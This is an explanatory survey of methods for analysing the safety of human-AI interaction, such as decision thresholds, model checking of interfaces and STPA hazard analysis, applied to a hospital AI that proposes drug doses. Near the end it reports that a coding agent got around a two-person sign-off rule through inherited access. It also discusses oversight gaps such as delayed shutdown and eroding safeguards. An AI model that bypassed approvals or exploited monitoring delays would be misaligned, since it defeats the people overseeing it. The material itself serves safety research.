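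Whether the equation holds for the nurse depends on what the analyst counts as an effect. If only entries in the hospital's software count, cancelling an approved dose can satisfy the equation, but if the drug in the patient's blood also counts, the equation fails as soon as the pump starts. An analyst could use the equation to list every action that nobody can reverse, since those most need a check beforehand.

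An extended version of the model separates the display from the result. A designer can then require any two states that look the same on the display to lead to the same result. A screen that shows "5" for both 5 milligrams and 5 micrograms breaks this rule. Software can check such properties automatically.

The model is limited to what a user could work out from the display and doesn't predict what a tired nurse will notice. It also assumes that the same inputs always have the same effect, but a language model can respond differently to the same request. To account for this, an analyst would have to replace each effect with a set of probabilities for the possible effects, and the undo equation would then compare probabilities instead of states.

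### When should a machine act unasked?

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, gave a rule for when software should act on a guess about what its user wants. His example was LookOut, a program that read a user's e-mail and offered to schedule meetings. A classifier, trained at first on about 1,000 messages, estimated the probability *p* that the user wanted to open the calendar or make an appointment. Four outcomes are possible, each with a utility, a number for how good it is for the user:

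| | User has the goal | User does not have the goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Software acts** | *u*(act, goal) | *u*(act, no goal) |
| **Software waits** | *u*(wait, goal) | *u*(wait, no goal) |

The expected utility of each option is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

- acting: *p* × *u*(act, goal) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(act, no goal)
- waiting: *p* × *u*(wait, goal) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(wait, no goal)

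At the threshold *p*\*, the two are equal. Call the benefit of a right action the gain, which is *u*(act, goal) − *u*(wait, goal), and the cost of a wrong one the loss, which is *u*(wait, no goal) − *u*(act, no goal). Setting the two expected utilities equal and rearranging gives *p*\* × gain = (1 − *p*\*) × loss, so

*p*\* = loss / (gain + loss).

If a wrong action does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the software should act only when the estimated probability that the action is right is above a threshold of 9/(1 + 9), or 90%.

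The software can also ask the user before acting. Suppose that acting gains 1 if the user has the goal and loses 9 if she doesn't, as before, and that asking first gains 0.8 or loses 0.2 in the same cases. Then the software should wait if the probability that she has the goal is below 20%, ask if it is between 20% and about 98%, and act if it is higher.

The utilities depend on the situation. Horvitz notes that interrupting someone who is deep in another task is more disruptive, which raises the threshold, while a rushed user loses more if the software does nothing, which lowers it. Lowering the threshold for rushed users could be dangerous in a hospital, because a rushed nurse is also less likely to notice a wrong action.

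Suppose the hospital is deciding whether the AI may give doses without approval, and each proposed dose has a 98% chance of being right. The hospital should allow this only if the harm from a wrong dose is less than 49 times the benefit of skipping a review. Skipping a review saves a few seconds of the nurse's time, so the rule strongly favours requiring her approval.

The answer depends on accurate estimates of how often the AI is right and how much harm its errors do. In the earlier example, the AI was right about 98% of doses overall but only 70% of children's doses. With a threshold of 0.9, an AI that used the overall figure would act on the children's doses too, and do more harm than good. Rare disasters also raise the threshold. If one wrong dose in 100 is fatal, and the loss from a death is 10,000 times the gain instead of nine times, the average loss rises to about 109 times the gain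 and the threshold to 0.99. A designer who had seen only ordinary errors would set the threshold at 0.9 and have no reason to doubt it.

Horvitz collected data on how long users read a message before they wanted help, but he did not report whether people did better with LookOut than without it. The rule has lasted anyway, and Mutlu, in a 2026 lecture on interaction design, calls Horvitz's work the foundational framework for proactive systems.

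### Guidelines for systems that advise

Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, condensed two decades of advice into 18 rules. They collected 168 recommendations from companies, articles and research papers, grouped them into 35 concepts and cut those to 20. Eleven members of the team then tried the 20 on 13 products, after which they merged, split and dropped some to reach 18. The guidelines follow the course of use:

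| Stage | Examples |
|---|---|
| Initially | Make clear what the system can do and how often it may be wrong |
| During interaction | Choose the right moment to act or interrupt |
| When wrong | Make it easy to dismiss or correct the system, and explain what it did |
| Over time | Learn from the user, change cautiously and announce changes |

Wang and colleagues later sorted their incidents by similar stages.

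To test the guidelines, 49 design practitioners looked for examples in 20 popular products. The team removed duplicates and misunderstandings, which left 785 judgements: 313 cases where a product followed a guideline, 277 where it broke one, 89 that were neutral and 106 where the guideline didn't apply. Products often failed to explain their behaviour or to make clear how well they worked. Amershi and colleagues then reworded nine guidelines, and a panel of 11 experts preferred the new wording for all but one.

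The guidelines did well in this test of their relevance and clarity. The test didn't measure whether people make fewer mistakes with products that follow them, so a hospital can't assume that a compliant screen would raise the nurse's detection rate.

Amershi and colleagues don't exclude agents that act for the user, but hardly any of the products they studied were agents. Practitioners examined features such as shopping and music recommendations, route planning, e-mail filters and web search. These mostly advise or sort, and the user can ignore a bad song or route. The closest thing to an agent was a voice assistant that set reminders, which the user could edit afterwards. Making the system easy to dismiss or correct is good advice in such cases, but correction comes too late once an agent has deleted a drive or a pump has delivered a drug. None of the 18 guidelines covers which actions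 need permission beforehand or what an agent must never do.

The choice of products also influenced what the team left out. An early draft included separate guidelines on telling the user when to take control and on falling back to a human. The team found few examples of either in the products it inspected, so it merged both into a general guideline about doing less when in doubt. The two separate guidelines would be among the most important for an agent or for the nurse's AI. The team also left out Horvitz's principle of weighing costs and benefits, because designers can't see from the interface whether a system follows it. Amershi and colleagues expect that high-risk fields such as robot-assisted surgery may need specialized guidelines.

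Guidelines can also give too little help early in a project. Yildirim, Pushkarna and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating How Practitioners Use Human-AI Guidelines*, studied users of a comparable set of guidelines, the People + AI Guidebook. Practitioners used it to solve design problems, teach colleagues and communicate across teams. To avoid product failures, they also wanted more help with the early choice of what problem to solve. A hospital faces the same choice when it decides whether an AI should propose doses at all.

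### Notations and theories of interaction

In *Unpacking Human-AI interactions*, Tsiakas and Murray-Rust (2024) propose a middle ground between guidelines, which are too loose to derive anything from, and models such as PIE, which are too abstract for most designers. They describe an interaction as messages between a user and an AI model, such as a training example, a request for an explanation or a validation of a prediction. They call these messages interaction primitives and combine them into patterns. In one pattern, the user requests explanations to validate a decision, and in another, the user and the model negotiate until they agree.

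In the dose case, a designer could write down who sends what to whom, so that a programmer could see whether the pump must wait for the nurse's approval before starting. Tsiakas and Murray-Rust call their notation semi-formal. A diagram of messages doesn't include how likely the nurse is to read an explanation or to be right when she approves.

In *Interaction-Centered Intelligence*, Davis (2026) argues that researchers should study the interaction itself, not the person or the model, because creativity and meaning develop between the two over time. He wants to use records of activity to measure how an interaction unfolds, including how it drifts. His examples are drawing programs that work with an artist. Drift also matters for safety, since a nurse's checking can decline over months. However, Davis does not define failure, and the unexpected results that are welcome in a drawing are not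 acceptable in a prescription.

Gao and colleagues extend their account of joint cognitive systems to teams. In their model, each person or AI perceives, acts and updates its own picture of the situation, while the team builds a shared understanding and coordinates control. They add a model of social understanding, which runs from observable facts, such as tone of voice, through inferences about motives to intentions and emotions. They acknowledge that they have too little long-term data to assess effects such as loss of skill or dependence on the AI, which a hospital would most want to predict before relying on such a team for years.

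### How the methods compare on the four jobs

The methods differ widely in how much they contribute to the four jobs of a framework for safety analysis:

| Method | What it represents | What counts as failure | What an analyst can derive | Use in a deployment decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keystroke-level model | An expert's actions on a given screen | Taking too long | Time per task | Whether staff have time to check |
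| Computational rationality | A person's limits, beliefs and rewards in a given task | Whatever the analyst specifies | The person's likely strategy | When checking is likely to lapse |
| Norman's gulfs | Goals, available actions and feedback | The user can't act or can't tell what happened | Nothing exact | Which faults to fix before a trial |
| PIE model | Inputs, effects and display | Breaking a stated property | A proof or a counterexample | Which errors nobody can undo |
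| Horvitz's rule | The user's probable goal and four utilities | Choosing the option with lower expected utility | A threshold | Whether the AI should act, ask or wait |
| The 18 guidelines | The interface at four stages of use | Breaking a guideline | Nothing exact | What to improve on the screen |
| Interaction primitives | Messages between user and model | Not defined | Nothing exact | Where the user can step in |

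No method does all four jobs well for the nurse. Together, the methods cover what she can see, understand and undo better than human reliability analysis does, but they offer little help with rare, severe harm. The keystroke-level model excludes errors, and Horvitz's rule needs the probability and severity of a disaster as inputs.

User testing, the field's usual remedy for gaps in theory, doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a confusing screen leads nurses to approve a fatal dose once in 10,000 proposals. A usability test in which 20 nurses each review 50 doses would be large by the field's standards, but it would have only about a 10% chance of including even one such approval. A hospital with 1,000 proposals a day would average one fatal approval every ten days.

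## Can a computer prove that an interface will not mislead its operator?

A usability test will usually miss an error that occurs once in 10,000 proposals. In model checking, a technique from formal methods, a program works through everything that can happen in a model of the system, so it finds rare errors as reliably as common ones. But somebody has to build the model first, including any part that describes a person.

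### How model checking works

A model consists of variables and rules for changing them. A state is one combination of values, and a transition is a step from one state to another. Suppose three yes-or-no variables describe the nurse's approval screen, giving eight possible states: whether she has approved a dose, whether the current proposal is the one she saw, and whether the pump is running. A transition occurs when the nurse approves the dose on the screen, the AI revises its proposal because a new lab result has arrived, or the pump starts because she has approved a dose. The AI can't revise a dose once the pump has started.

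The analyst then writes down a property that the system should have. Temporal logic is a notation for statements about what happens over time. In one common version, AG means "in every state on every possible path" and EF means "in some state on at least one path". The nurse's hospital might require

AG not (pump running and dose not the one she saw).

The program, called a model checker, begins in the starting state and takes every possible transition. It does the same from each new state until it finds a violation or runs out of new states. In this case it finds a violation:

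1. The AI proposes 5 milligrams and the nurse approves.
2. A lab result arrives and the AI revises the dose to 8 milligrams.
3. The approval still stands, so the pump starts and delivers 8 milligrams.

A list of steps like this is a counterexample, and it shows the designer what to fix. If every revision cancels the approval, the program checks every reachable state without finding a violation, which proves that the property holds for this model. A pump that never started would also satisfy the property, so an analyst would add a second property, such as that the pump can always start after an approval.

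The other main method is theorem proving, in which an analyst uses a program to help derive the property from axioms. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu explain in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction* (2013) that theorem proving can handle systems with too many states to search, but that highly trained experts have to guide it.

### A pump that hid what it was doing

*Modelling and analysing the interactive behaviour of an infusion pump* (Campos and Harrison, 2011) applies model checking to the Alaris GP, a hospital pump that delivers drugs into a vein. Campos and Harrison wanted to help hospitals choose between competing pumps, whose differences are hard to spot in a manual or a short trial. Their model has three layers: the pumping process, this pump's buttons and display, and clinicians' activities, such as confirming the volume against the prescription. Modelling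 a rival pump would mostly involve work on the middle layer.

A nurse needs to know whether the drug is flowing. Three messages on the top line of the display indicated that it was, so the property was

AG (pump infusing ⇔ top line shows message 1, 2 or 3).

The symbol ⇔ means "if and only if", so the property is violated if the pump runs without one of the messages showing, or if one of them shows while the pump is not running. According to the review by Bolton and colleagues, the check failed because pressing a certain function key during an infusion replaced the top line with a different message while the drug kept flowing.

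A nurse who looked at the display at that moment might think the pump had stopped, although she might notice the running light, which the model also includes. The violation shows that the top line can fail to indicate that the pump is running, but not that a nurse will be misled. Bolton and colleagues recommend that a usability expert examine every such finding. Campos and Harrison worked from the manual and a simulation, so any difference between those and the real pump could produce a false alarm or hide a fault.

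Model checking is also useful for checks so tedious that few human testers would complete them. For a syringe pump with 54 interface states, Campos and Harrison checked that a user could get from each state to every other, and all 54 × 53 = 2,862 ordered pairs passed.

### Comparing the machine with the operator's beliefs

The Alaris analysis didn't model the nurse's beliefs, so it could find only conditions that might lead to mode confusion, in which an operator believes the machine is in one mode when it is in another. Analysts can look for the confusion itself by applying the same events to a model of the machine and a model of the operator's beliefs, then searching for states where the two disagree. Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann did this for an aircraft autopilot and a car's cruise control.

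*Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) analysed an incident from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew simulators. One crew had clearance to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain entered that altitude and armed capture, a function that levels the aircraft off at the chosen height. Close to 5,000 feet, the autopilot switched to a levelling-off mode and disarmed capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb, which cancelled the levelling-off mode. Nothing was now set to stop the climb, and the only sign was a blank window on the panel. The captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

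Rushby described the autopilot with two variables, its climb mode (four values) and whether capture was armed. A third variable recorded whether the pilot thought capture was on, based on a simple belief that a pilot might hold, that capture stays on once armed until the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot switches it off. The belief is consistent with the machine if the pilot thinks capture is on exactly when the machine has it armed or is levelling off. The three variables have at most 16 combinations. Under Rushby's rules, the belief can become inconsistent with the machine after three events: the pilot arms capture, the aircraft nears the altitude, and the pilot selects a new climb mode.

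Rushby already knew about the incident, so this was a demonstration rather than a discovery. He also wrote that he had no idea whether his model matched the real autopilot. But a designer could have checked a model this small before anyone flew the aircraft, whereas NASA's crews had to fly two-hour missions to reveal the same problem.

The dose system could have a similar fault. Suppose that its display shows a number without a unit, and that the system starts in milligrams, as the nurse knows. She can press a key to switch between milligrams and micrograms. The system also switches to micrograms by itself when she opens a child's record, which nobody has told her. Four combinations of unit and belief are possible, and a search reaches all of them:

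| System's unit | Nurse's belief | Shortest way to get there | If she approves "5", the patient gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milligrams | Milligrams | Starting state | What she intended |
| Micrograms | Micrograms | She presses the unit key | What she intended |
| Micrograms | Milligrams | She opens a child's record | A thousandth of what she intended |
| Milligrams | Micrograms | She opens a child's record, then presses the unit key | A thousand times what she intended |

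A designer might foresee the underdose but could easily miss the overdose, which happens because the nurse is being careful. She wants micrograms for a child, so she presses the key, which switches the system back to milligrams.

One remedy is to show the unit next to the number. The beliefs then always match, as long as the nurse reads the unit after every change. If the model lets her skip this, the search finds the same two errors again. Another remedy is to stop the system from changing units by itself. This works even if she never reads the unit, but only if she remembers which keys she has pressed and nobody else has pressed any. Both remedies pass the check, so the hospital has to decide which assumption about its nurses is more realistic.

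Heymann and Degani also proposed a way to generate a mental model instead of checking an existing one. The analyst lists the conditions that an operator must be able to tell apart, and an algorithm merges the machine's other states as far as it can without creating confusion. The resulting model is simple but still safe to work from, and a designer can use it to decide what the display must show.

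### Adding procedures and slips

A belief doesn't determine what the nurse will do next. Human factors specialists describe people's actions with task models, which break a goal into activities and finally into single actions, with conditions for when each one starts, repeats and ends. In *A Systematic Approach to Model Checking Human–Automation Interaction Using Task Analytic Models*, Bolton, Siminiceanu and Bass (2011) created a task-modelling language called the enhanced operator function model (EOFM) and a program that translates models written in it for a model checker.

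Their example is a driver with cruise control who is approaching a traffic light. The model covers the car, the light, any merging traffic and the driver's procedures, and the property is that the car never enters the intersection on red. The model checker found this counterexample:

1. The driver reaches the speed he wants, switches on the cruise control and takes his foot off the accelerator.
2. Another car tries to merge, so he accelerates to get ahead of it.
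3. The light turns yellow, and he releases the accelerator to roll to a stop.
4. He feels the car slow down, so he does nothing more.
5. The car slows only to its cruising speed and goes through the red light.

Every part of the car worked, and the driver followed his procedures throughout. Bolton and colleagues then added an indicator light for the cruise control and had the driver check it before rolling to a stop, and the property then held. Both results depend on the model of the driver. The modelled driver forgets that he switched on the cruise control, and the team notes that it wouldn't have found the problem if the model had included his memory. The fix works only because the modelled driver always checks the light.

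Operators also make slips. In *Generating phenotypical erroneous human behavior to evaluate human–automation interaction using model checking*, Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu (2012) had a program add slips to a task model. At any step, the operator might omit an action, repeat it or do a different one, up to a set number of slips. They tested this on a model of a radiation machine loosely based on the Therac-25, which killed several patients in the 1980s. The machine has a weak electron beam and an X-ray beam about 100 times stronger, which is safe only with a metal spreader in place.

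The model had 1,648 states and was safe when the operator made no slips, but it was unsafe when one slip was allowed. In the unsafe case, the operator pressed "X" for X-ray instead of "E" for electron beam, noticed, went back and corrected the mistake. The spreader moved out of the way at once, but the beam took longer to change, and she fired it while it was still at X-ray strength. The team changed the design so that the machine signals it is ready only after the beam has reached the right power. The new design was safe with up to four slips.

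How many doses a proof covers depends on how many slips it allows for. Suppose that approving a dose takes ten actions and that the nurse has an independent 1% chance of a slip at each. She then makes two or more slips on about 0.4% of doses. At 1,000 doses a day, a proof that allows for one slip would leave out about four doses daily. A proof that allows for four slips would leave out about one dose in 41 million, or roughly one a century. These figures depend heavily on the assumption that slips are independent, which may fail when an exhausted nurse makes several in a row.

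Analysts can also build such probabilities into the model itself. *Probabilistic Model Checking*, a 2025 survey, describes how researchers gave each transition a probability and calculated the reliability of a pharmacy's procedures. They got their human error rates by applying Hollnagel's CREAM to expert estimates, so the results can be no more accurate than those estimates.

Cognitive models also represent why a person makes an error. In one example from the review by Bolton and colleagues, researchers modelled a cash machine customer who stops once she has achieved her main goal. Using a theorem prover, they showed that she could take the money and leave her card behind. They then redesigned the machine to return the card first and proved that this fixed the problem. The researchers did not have to specify forgetting the card as a possible error, because it followed from the rule about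 goals.

### When the model gets too large

The number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of variables, a problem known as state explosion. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations, and 40 have more than a trillion. Campos and Harrison's complete pump model had about 1.3 billion reachable states, even after they reduced the ranges of the infusion rate and volume. A laptop checked all the properties in less than 20 minutes without the layer for clinicians' activities, but took about 20 minutes per property with that layer.

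Adding people to a model can reduce or increase its complexity. Bolton and Bass (2010), in *Formally verifying human-automation interaction as part of a system model*, found that their models of a pain-relief pump were too large to check when the user could do anything at any time. Restricting the user to a realistic procedure reduced the complexity by ruling out many actions, but the checks took longer. Including slips in the model adds states back. In the benchmarks for the slip generator, the number of states and the running time both grew roughly exponentially with the number of slips, and a case with eight slips and 16 possible actions exceeded the computer's 16 gigabytes of memory.

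Modern computers have more memory, but a program that stores each state separately needs a thousand times as much to handle only about ten more yes-or-no variables. Symbolic model checkers do much better because they store large sets of states in compressed form. They handled some of the EOFM benchmarks with over half a trillion states.

Continuous quantities are also hard to analyse. In 2013, according to Bolton and colleagues, methods that combined them with discrete states could handle about half a dozen. The level of a drug in the blood is continuous, so an analyst would probably divide it into "too low", "safe" and "too high". Such simplifications needn't make a proof invalid. Rushby deliberately allowed impossible sequences, such as an aircraft reaching its altitude before coming near it. If a model with too many behaviours never violates a safety property, a more accurate model without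 the extra ones won't either. However, the extra behaviours can cause false alarms, which somebody has to investigate.

Some analysts use model checking for part of the problem and another method for the rest. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combines it with simulation to look for ways automation could surprise pilots. Simulation can include more realistic detail than model checking, but it covers only the runs that somebody tries.

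### Is the human model true?

The most serious problem is that the model of the person may be wrong, which faster computers can't solve. Bolton and colleagues cite Donald Norman's observation that people's mental models are incomplete, unstable and hard to "run" in their heads. The models also lack firm boundaries and leave out a lot to save effort. The nurse may be unsure which unit the system is using, hold one belief in the morning and another by evening, or never have thought about units at all. A variable that always equals either "milligrams" or "micrograms" represents none of these possibilities. The 2023 *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* still describes extracting an accurate mental model from an operator as a challenge.

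Rushby's answer is that the analyst doesn't need to know what any particular operator believes. He was looking for designs that are prone to error, so he only needed to test beliefs that training materials or experts suggest are plausible. This is a good answer when the search finds a problem. If a reasonable belief leads to a thousandfold overdose, the hospital should change the screen, whether or not a particular nurse holds it. The answer is much weaker when the search finds nothing, because a proof based on one plausible belief doesn't cover a nurse who believes something else.

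Even doubtful assumptions about the person are worth writing down. According to Kress-Gazit and colleagues, doing so shows where a guarantee stops and helps designers build systems that fail gracefully when an assumption is false. They also describe runtime monitoring, in which software checks during operation that the system is behaving as specified. If the hospital's proof assumes that the nurse reads the unit, the software could also flag any approval that comes too quickly for her to have read it.

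An analyst can test such an assumption in advance, as Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues (2025) did for aviation in *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems*. They modelled a pilot together with an assistant that warns of unreliable position sensors and learns which warnings the pilot wants. They first assumed that the pilot always answers a warning. When they removed that assumption, two requirements failed. One was simply that the pilot answers. The other limited when an unreliable sensor may stay in use, and in a two-step counterexample, the aircraft was still using one although a reliable sensor was available. In their flight simulator scenario, the assistant can switch sensors itself if the pilot hasn't responded within five seconds.

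Writing down the requirements can also reveal problems before anyone proves anything. In *Plenty to FRET About*, Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) took 146 requirements for a robot that helps people get dressed and translated them into temporal logic with a NASA tool. "Timely" became 30 seconds in one requirement and five time steps in another. Two pairs of requirements conflicted because one required the robot to confirm an ambiguous or risky command immediately, while the other required it to use more than one means of communication before confirming.

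A precisely worded requirement can still be wrong. Based on laboratory experience, an expert took detecting possible collisions with "a high level of accuracy" to mean a probability of at least 0.9, which a robot could meet while missing one possible collision in ten. The tool also ignored probabilities when checking for conflicts, and some of its other checks timed out.

### Systems without a list of modes

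Rushby could compare an autopilot's modes with the pilot's beliefs because an autopilot has only a handful of modes, which its engineers can list. An analyst can't list a language model's modes and compare them with the nurse's beliefs in the same way, because the model's behaviour depends on everything in the conversation so far, and it may answer the same question differently the next time.

The software around a language model is easier to analyse. It determines who must approve an action, which tools the AI may use and what happens if nobody answers, and each of these can have just a few states. The analyst can treat the AI as a component that might propose any dose at any time and still prove that the pump never starts without an approval. Such a check could also have exposed how Amazon's coding agent avoided the rule that two people must sign off a change, but only if the analyst had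 included the access that the agent inherited from an engineer. In *Making Model Checking Usable & Accessible for HIT Workflows*, Mercer, Pierson and Butler demonstrated a tool for such checks on a system in which patients at home, an AI and clinicians monitor the patient's condition together. Staff can read and criticize the workflow as an ordinary diagram, which the tool translates for a model checker.

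Some analysis of beliefs also applies here. The nurse may think that the AI has used this morning's lab result when it has only yesterday's. The hospital's software could record and display whether the AI has the new result, so an analyst can treat this fact like the unit in the earlier example. But if the AI has the right result and misinterprets it, there may be no variable to display.

For those cases, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, suggest questions that don't depend on modes: how much the output varies if the input stays the same, how much it changes after a small change to the input, and how the system reports its confidence. The hospital could submit the same patient's record 20 times and count the different doses, then change the patient's weight by 1% and repeat the test. Larwood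 and colleagues trace each type of failure through a diagram of the team's work. In their invented air traffic example, a controller who can't understand the AI's recommendations may start to ignore them or follow them blindly. The method helps to find risks early, but it doesn't prove that any risk is absent.

The aviation example has the same gap. Ganeriwala and colleagues modelled the messages between the pilot and the assistant, but left the learning process out of their formal model. They could therefore check what happens when the pilot doesn't answer, but not whether the assistant learns to stop giving a warning the pilot will need.

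### When AI writes the proofs

Theorem proving is becoming much less laborious, because AI systems can now write proofs that a computer checks. In an early example, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. It wrote its proofs in the language of Lean, a program that checks each step, so the reader doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the proof. If AI can do the same for software and medical devices, theorem proving will need less work from trained experts, and more hospitals and manufacturers could afford it. It would be especially useful for systems with too many states to search.

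Lean checks that a conclusion follows from the stated definitions and assumptions. If one assumption is that the nurse reads the unit after every change, a correct proof is no evidence that she does. Much of the effort also comes before the proof. Turning the dressing robot's requirements into logic took ten weeks, including about ten hours of discussion with an expert about what they meant. AI may well speed up the translation, but someone who knows the work still has to define "timely", and someone has to watch nurses use the screen to see whether they read the unit.

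## How do engineers search a whole system for unsafe interactions?

A model checker can only check properties that somebody has thought of. To find out what to check, engineers use hazard analysis, a search for the dangerous conditions a system could enter and their causes. One method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson developed, analyses people, software and organizations together.

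### Accidents without a broken part

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes an accident in which no component had failed. An airliner landing in Moscow in 2012 touched down so softly, in a crosswind, that switches on the wheels did not register its weight. The thrust reversers, which use the engines to slow an aircraft, therefore wouldn't deploy. The pilots expected them to work as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner. This pushed the aircraft forward, and it hit a highway embankment.

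Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats such accidents as failures of control. A system is safe as long as it stays within certain constraints, which controllers are responsible for enforcing. A controller can be a person, a program or an organization. It sends control actions to the process it controls and receives feedback from it. It also has a model of the process, called a process model, and some way of choosing actions based on that model. The Moscow pilots' process model was wrong because they believed that engine power would slow the aircraft. Manual control theory describes a similar loop with equations, but STAMP uses none, so it can include a hospital's management as easily as a pump.

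### The four steps of STPA

Engineers first name the losses that nobody will accept and the hazards that could lead to them. In the dose case, the losses might be a patient injured by a drug and a patient suffering for lack of treatment. The matching hazards are the pump delivering an unsafe dose and a patient not getting a drug they urgently need. Engineers then reverse each hazard to get a constraint, such as "the pump must not deliver an unsafe dose".

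The second step is to draw the control structure:

| Controller | Controls | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital management | Nurse and AI | Sets staffing and approval rules, installs new AI versions | Incident reports, audits |
| AI | The proposal the nurse sees | Proposes or revises a dose | Patient's record, lab results |
| Nurse | Pump | Approves or changes the dose, stops the pump | Approval screen, alarms, the patient's condition |
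| Pump | Flow of the drug into the patient | Runs at the set rate | Flow sensor |

The third step is to ask how each control action could be unsafe. There are four types:

| Type | Example from the dose case |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The nurse doesn't stop the pump when a blood test shows that the drug is building up |
| Given when harmful | The nurse approves a dose that is too high for a patient with failing kidneys |
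| Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The nurse approves a dose before the morning's kidney result has arrived |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The pump stays at its high starting rate after the drug has reached the intended level |

The type can depend on how the analyst words the action. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) classes it as an action not given when a person fails to overturn a wrong AI recommendation and a citizen loses benefits as a result. The nurse who approves a harmful dose makes much the same mistake, but it counts as an action given because the listed action is "approve". The choice doesn't matter much as long as the analysis includes the mistake.

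The fourth step is to find scenarios that would cause each unsafe action. For example, the nurse may check a dose properly but approve it too early because she mistakenly believes, as described earlier, that the AI has used this morning's kidney result when it has only yesterday's.

Thomas has since made this step more systematic. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, set out his four guiding questions, which lead to different scenarios in the dose case:

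1. Could the controller act unsafely with correct feedback? The screen says "kidney result: yesterday", but the nurse approves anyway because the AI has been right for weeks.
2. Could wrong or late feedback cause the unsafe action? The screen shows only the dose, so she assumes that the AI has today's result.
3. Could the right action fail to get through? She presses "stop", but the network loses the command.
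4. Could the right action get through without the expected effect? The pump stops, but the patient's kidneys clear the drug so slowly that its level stays dangerous.

Showing the date of the kidney result would fix only the second problem. In the third and fourth scenarios the nurse does everything right, so training her better wouldn't help.

### More detail about the person

Basic STPA describes a nurse and a pump in the same terms. In an extension that Megan France developed at MIT in 2017, analysts also examine how a human controller chooses an action, what she believes and how she came to believe it. They separate beliefs about the state of the process, about how the process behaves and about the surroundings. These beliefs can be wrong for different reasons. A misleading display might make the nurse believe that the pump has stopped, and poor training might make her believe that the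 AI recalculates whenever a result arrives. She might believe that a colleague is watching the patient because one was until the shift changed.

These questions are useful for finding causes, but they don't predict how often a nurse will hold any of these beliefs.

### Fault trees and everyday variation

An analyst who draws a fault tree starts with the harmful event and works backwards to its causes. A harmful dose reaches a patient if the AI proposes one and the nurse misses it, or if the pump malfunctions. The first branch has a probability of 0.2%, as calculated earlier. If the pump malfunctions on one dose in 100,000, the total is about 0.201%. The hospital can see from these figures, but not from an STPA table, that a better pump would hardly reduce the risk.

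Leveson and Thomas object that this calculation works only if the parts behave in the system as they do alone, with no feedback between them. That is false in the dose case, because the nurse checks less closely as the AI improves. A fault-tree analyst could still add an event such as "nurse believes the AI has today's result", but the method wouldn't prompt the analyst to think of it.

Engineers can use Erik Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to look for accidents that arise when everybody is working normally. The analyst describes each activity by up to six aspects. For the nurse's check, the input is the proposed dose and the output is her decision. A precondition is that she has identified the patient, the resource is her attention, the control is the hospital's approval rule, and the time limit is the end of the drug round. The output of one activity can become an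 aspect of another, so variation in one can spread to the other. For example, the laboratory might run 20 minutes late while the AI sends its proposals in a batch and a colleague is on break. None of these is unusual, but together they could lead the nurse to approve 30 doses without any kidney results.

Carlucci and colleagues applied FRAM to a company whose engineers use an AI coding agent. They describe how safeguards could weaken together over months as staff grant exceptions to permissions, remove alerts that never find anything and review more code in the same time. Each change is reasonable but reduces the margin for error. Reviewers also read the agent's explanation alongside its code, so even a careful reviewer may check whether the code matches the explanation instead of judging the code independently.

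FRAM requires the analyst to watch how people really work, but Carlucci and colleagues had only public documents. It also assumes that technology varies little, which isn't true of AI agents, and that nobody is trying to bypass the controls.

### Does STPA find more than older methods?

According to Leveson and Thomas, in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found, plus many others, and took much less time. In some cases the analysts didn't know the system had already had an accident, and only STPA found the cause. That is a strong kind of test, but Leveson invented STPA, and her handbook with Thomas refers readers to workshop presentations for the details.

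Other comparisons are less favourable or too small to support firm conclusions. In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), 21 students at the University of Stuttgart looked for software safety requirements. STPA was more effective than fault trees or failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which lists the ways each component can fail. But it took the most time, contrary to the handbook's claim.

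*Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks* (McCormack, Read and Hulme) compared STPA with FRAM and two other methods on an invented workplace. STPA had the highest hit rate and the second-lowest rate of false alarms. However, only one analyst used each method, so STPA's result may be due to the analyst's skill. The study also scored the results against a benchmark analysis, which could itself have missed hazards.

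### Applications to AI

Carlucci and three colleagues also applied STPA to the coding agent. The three controllers in their control structure were a safety team, a software engineer and the agent itself. They listed six losses, eight hazards and 22 unsafe control actions, then generated about 250 scenarios and grouped them into 35 general ones. In one unsafe action, which tests of the AI model alone wouldn't reveal, the safety team shuts the agent down too late. According to the public material behind their analysis, humans review a flagged session about 30 minutes after it ends, so the team could correctly decide to shut the agent down and still have no effect.

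Carlucci and colleagues also examined the companies' published safety policies, using a related method designed for early plans. The policies name someone who can allow temporary use of a model inside the company before a full audit, but no one who can restrict its use again. Such a person may exist without appearing in public documents. Because those documents may be incomplete, the researchers can't say which of the hazards they identified occur in practice. They also acknowledge that they covered only some of the possible unsafe actions.

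*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) gives analysts a set of prompts for finding ways that people could lose control of an AI system. It uses a simple control loop and leaves out several harder cases, such as systems with many AI agents, or controllers that are part human and part AI. The second omission matters for the hospital because the nurse and her AI arguably make up such a controller.

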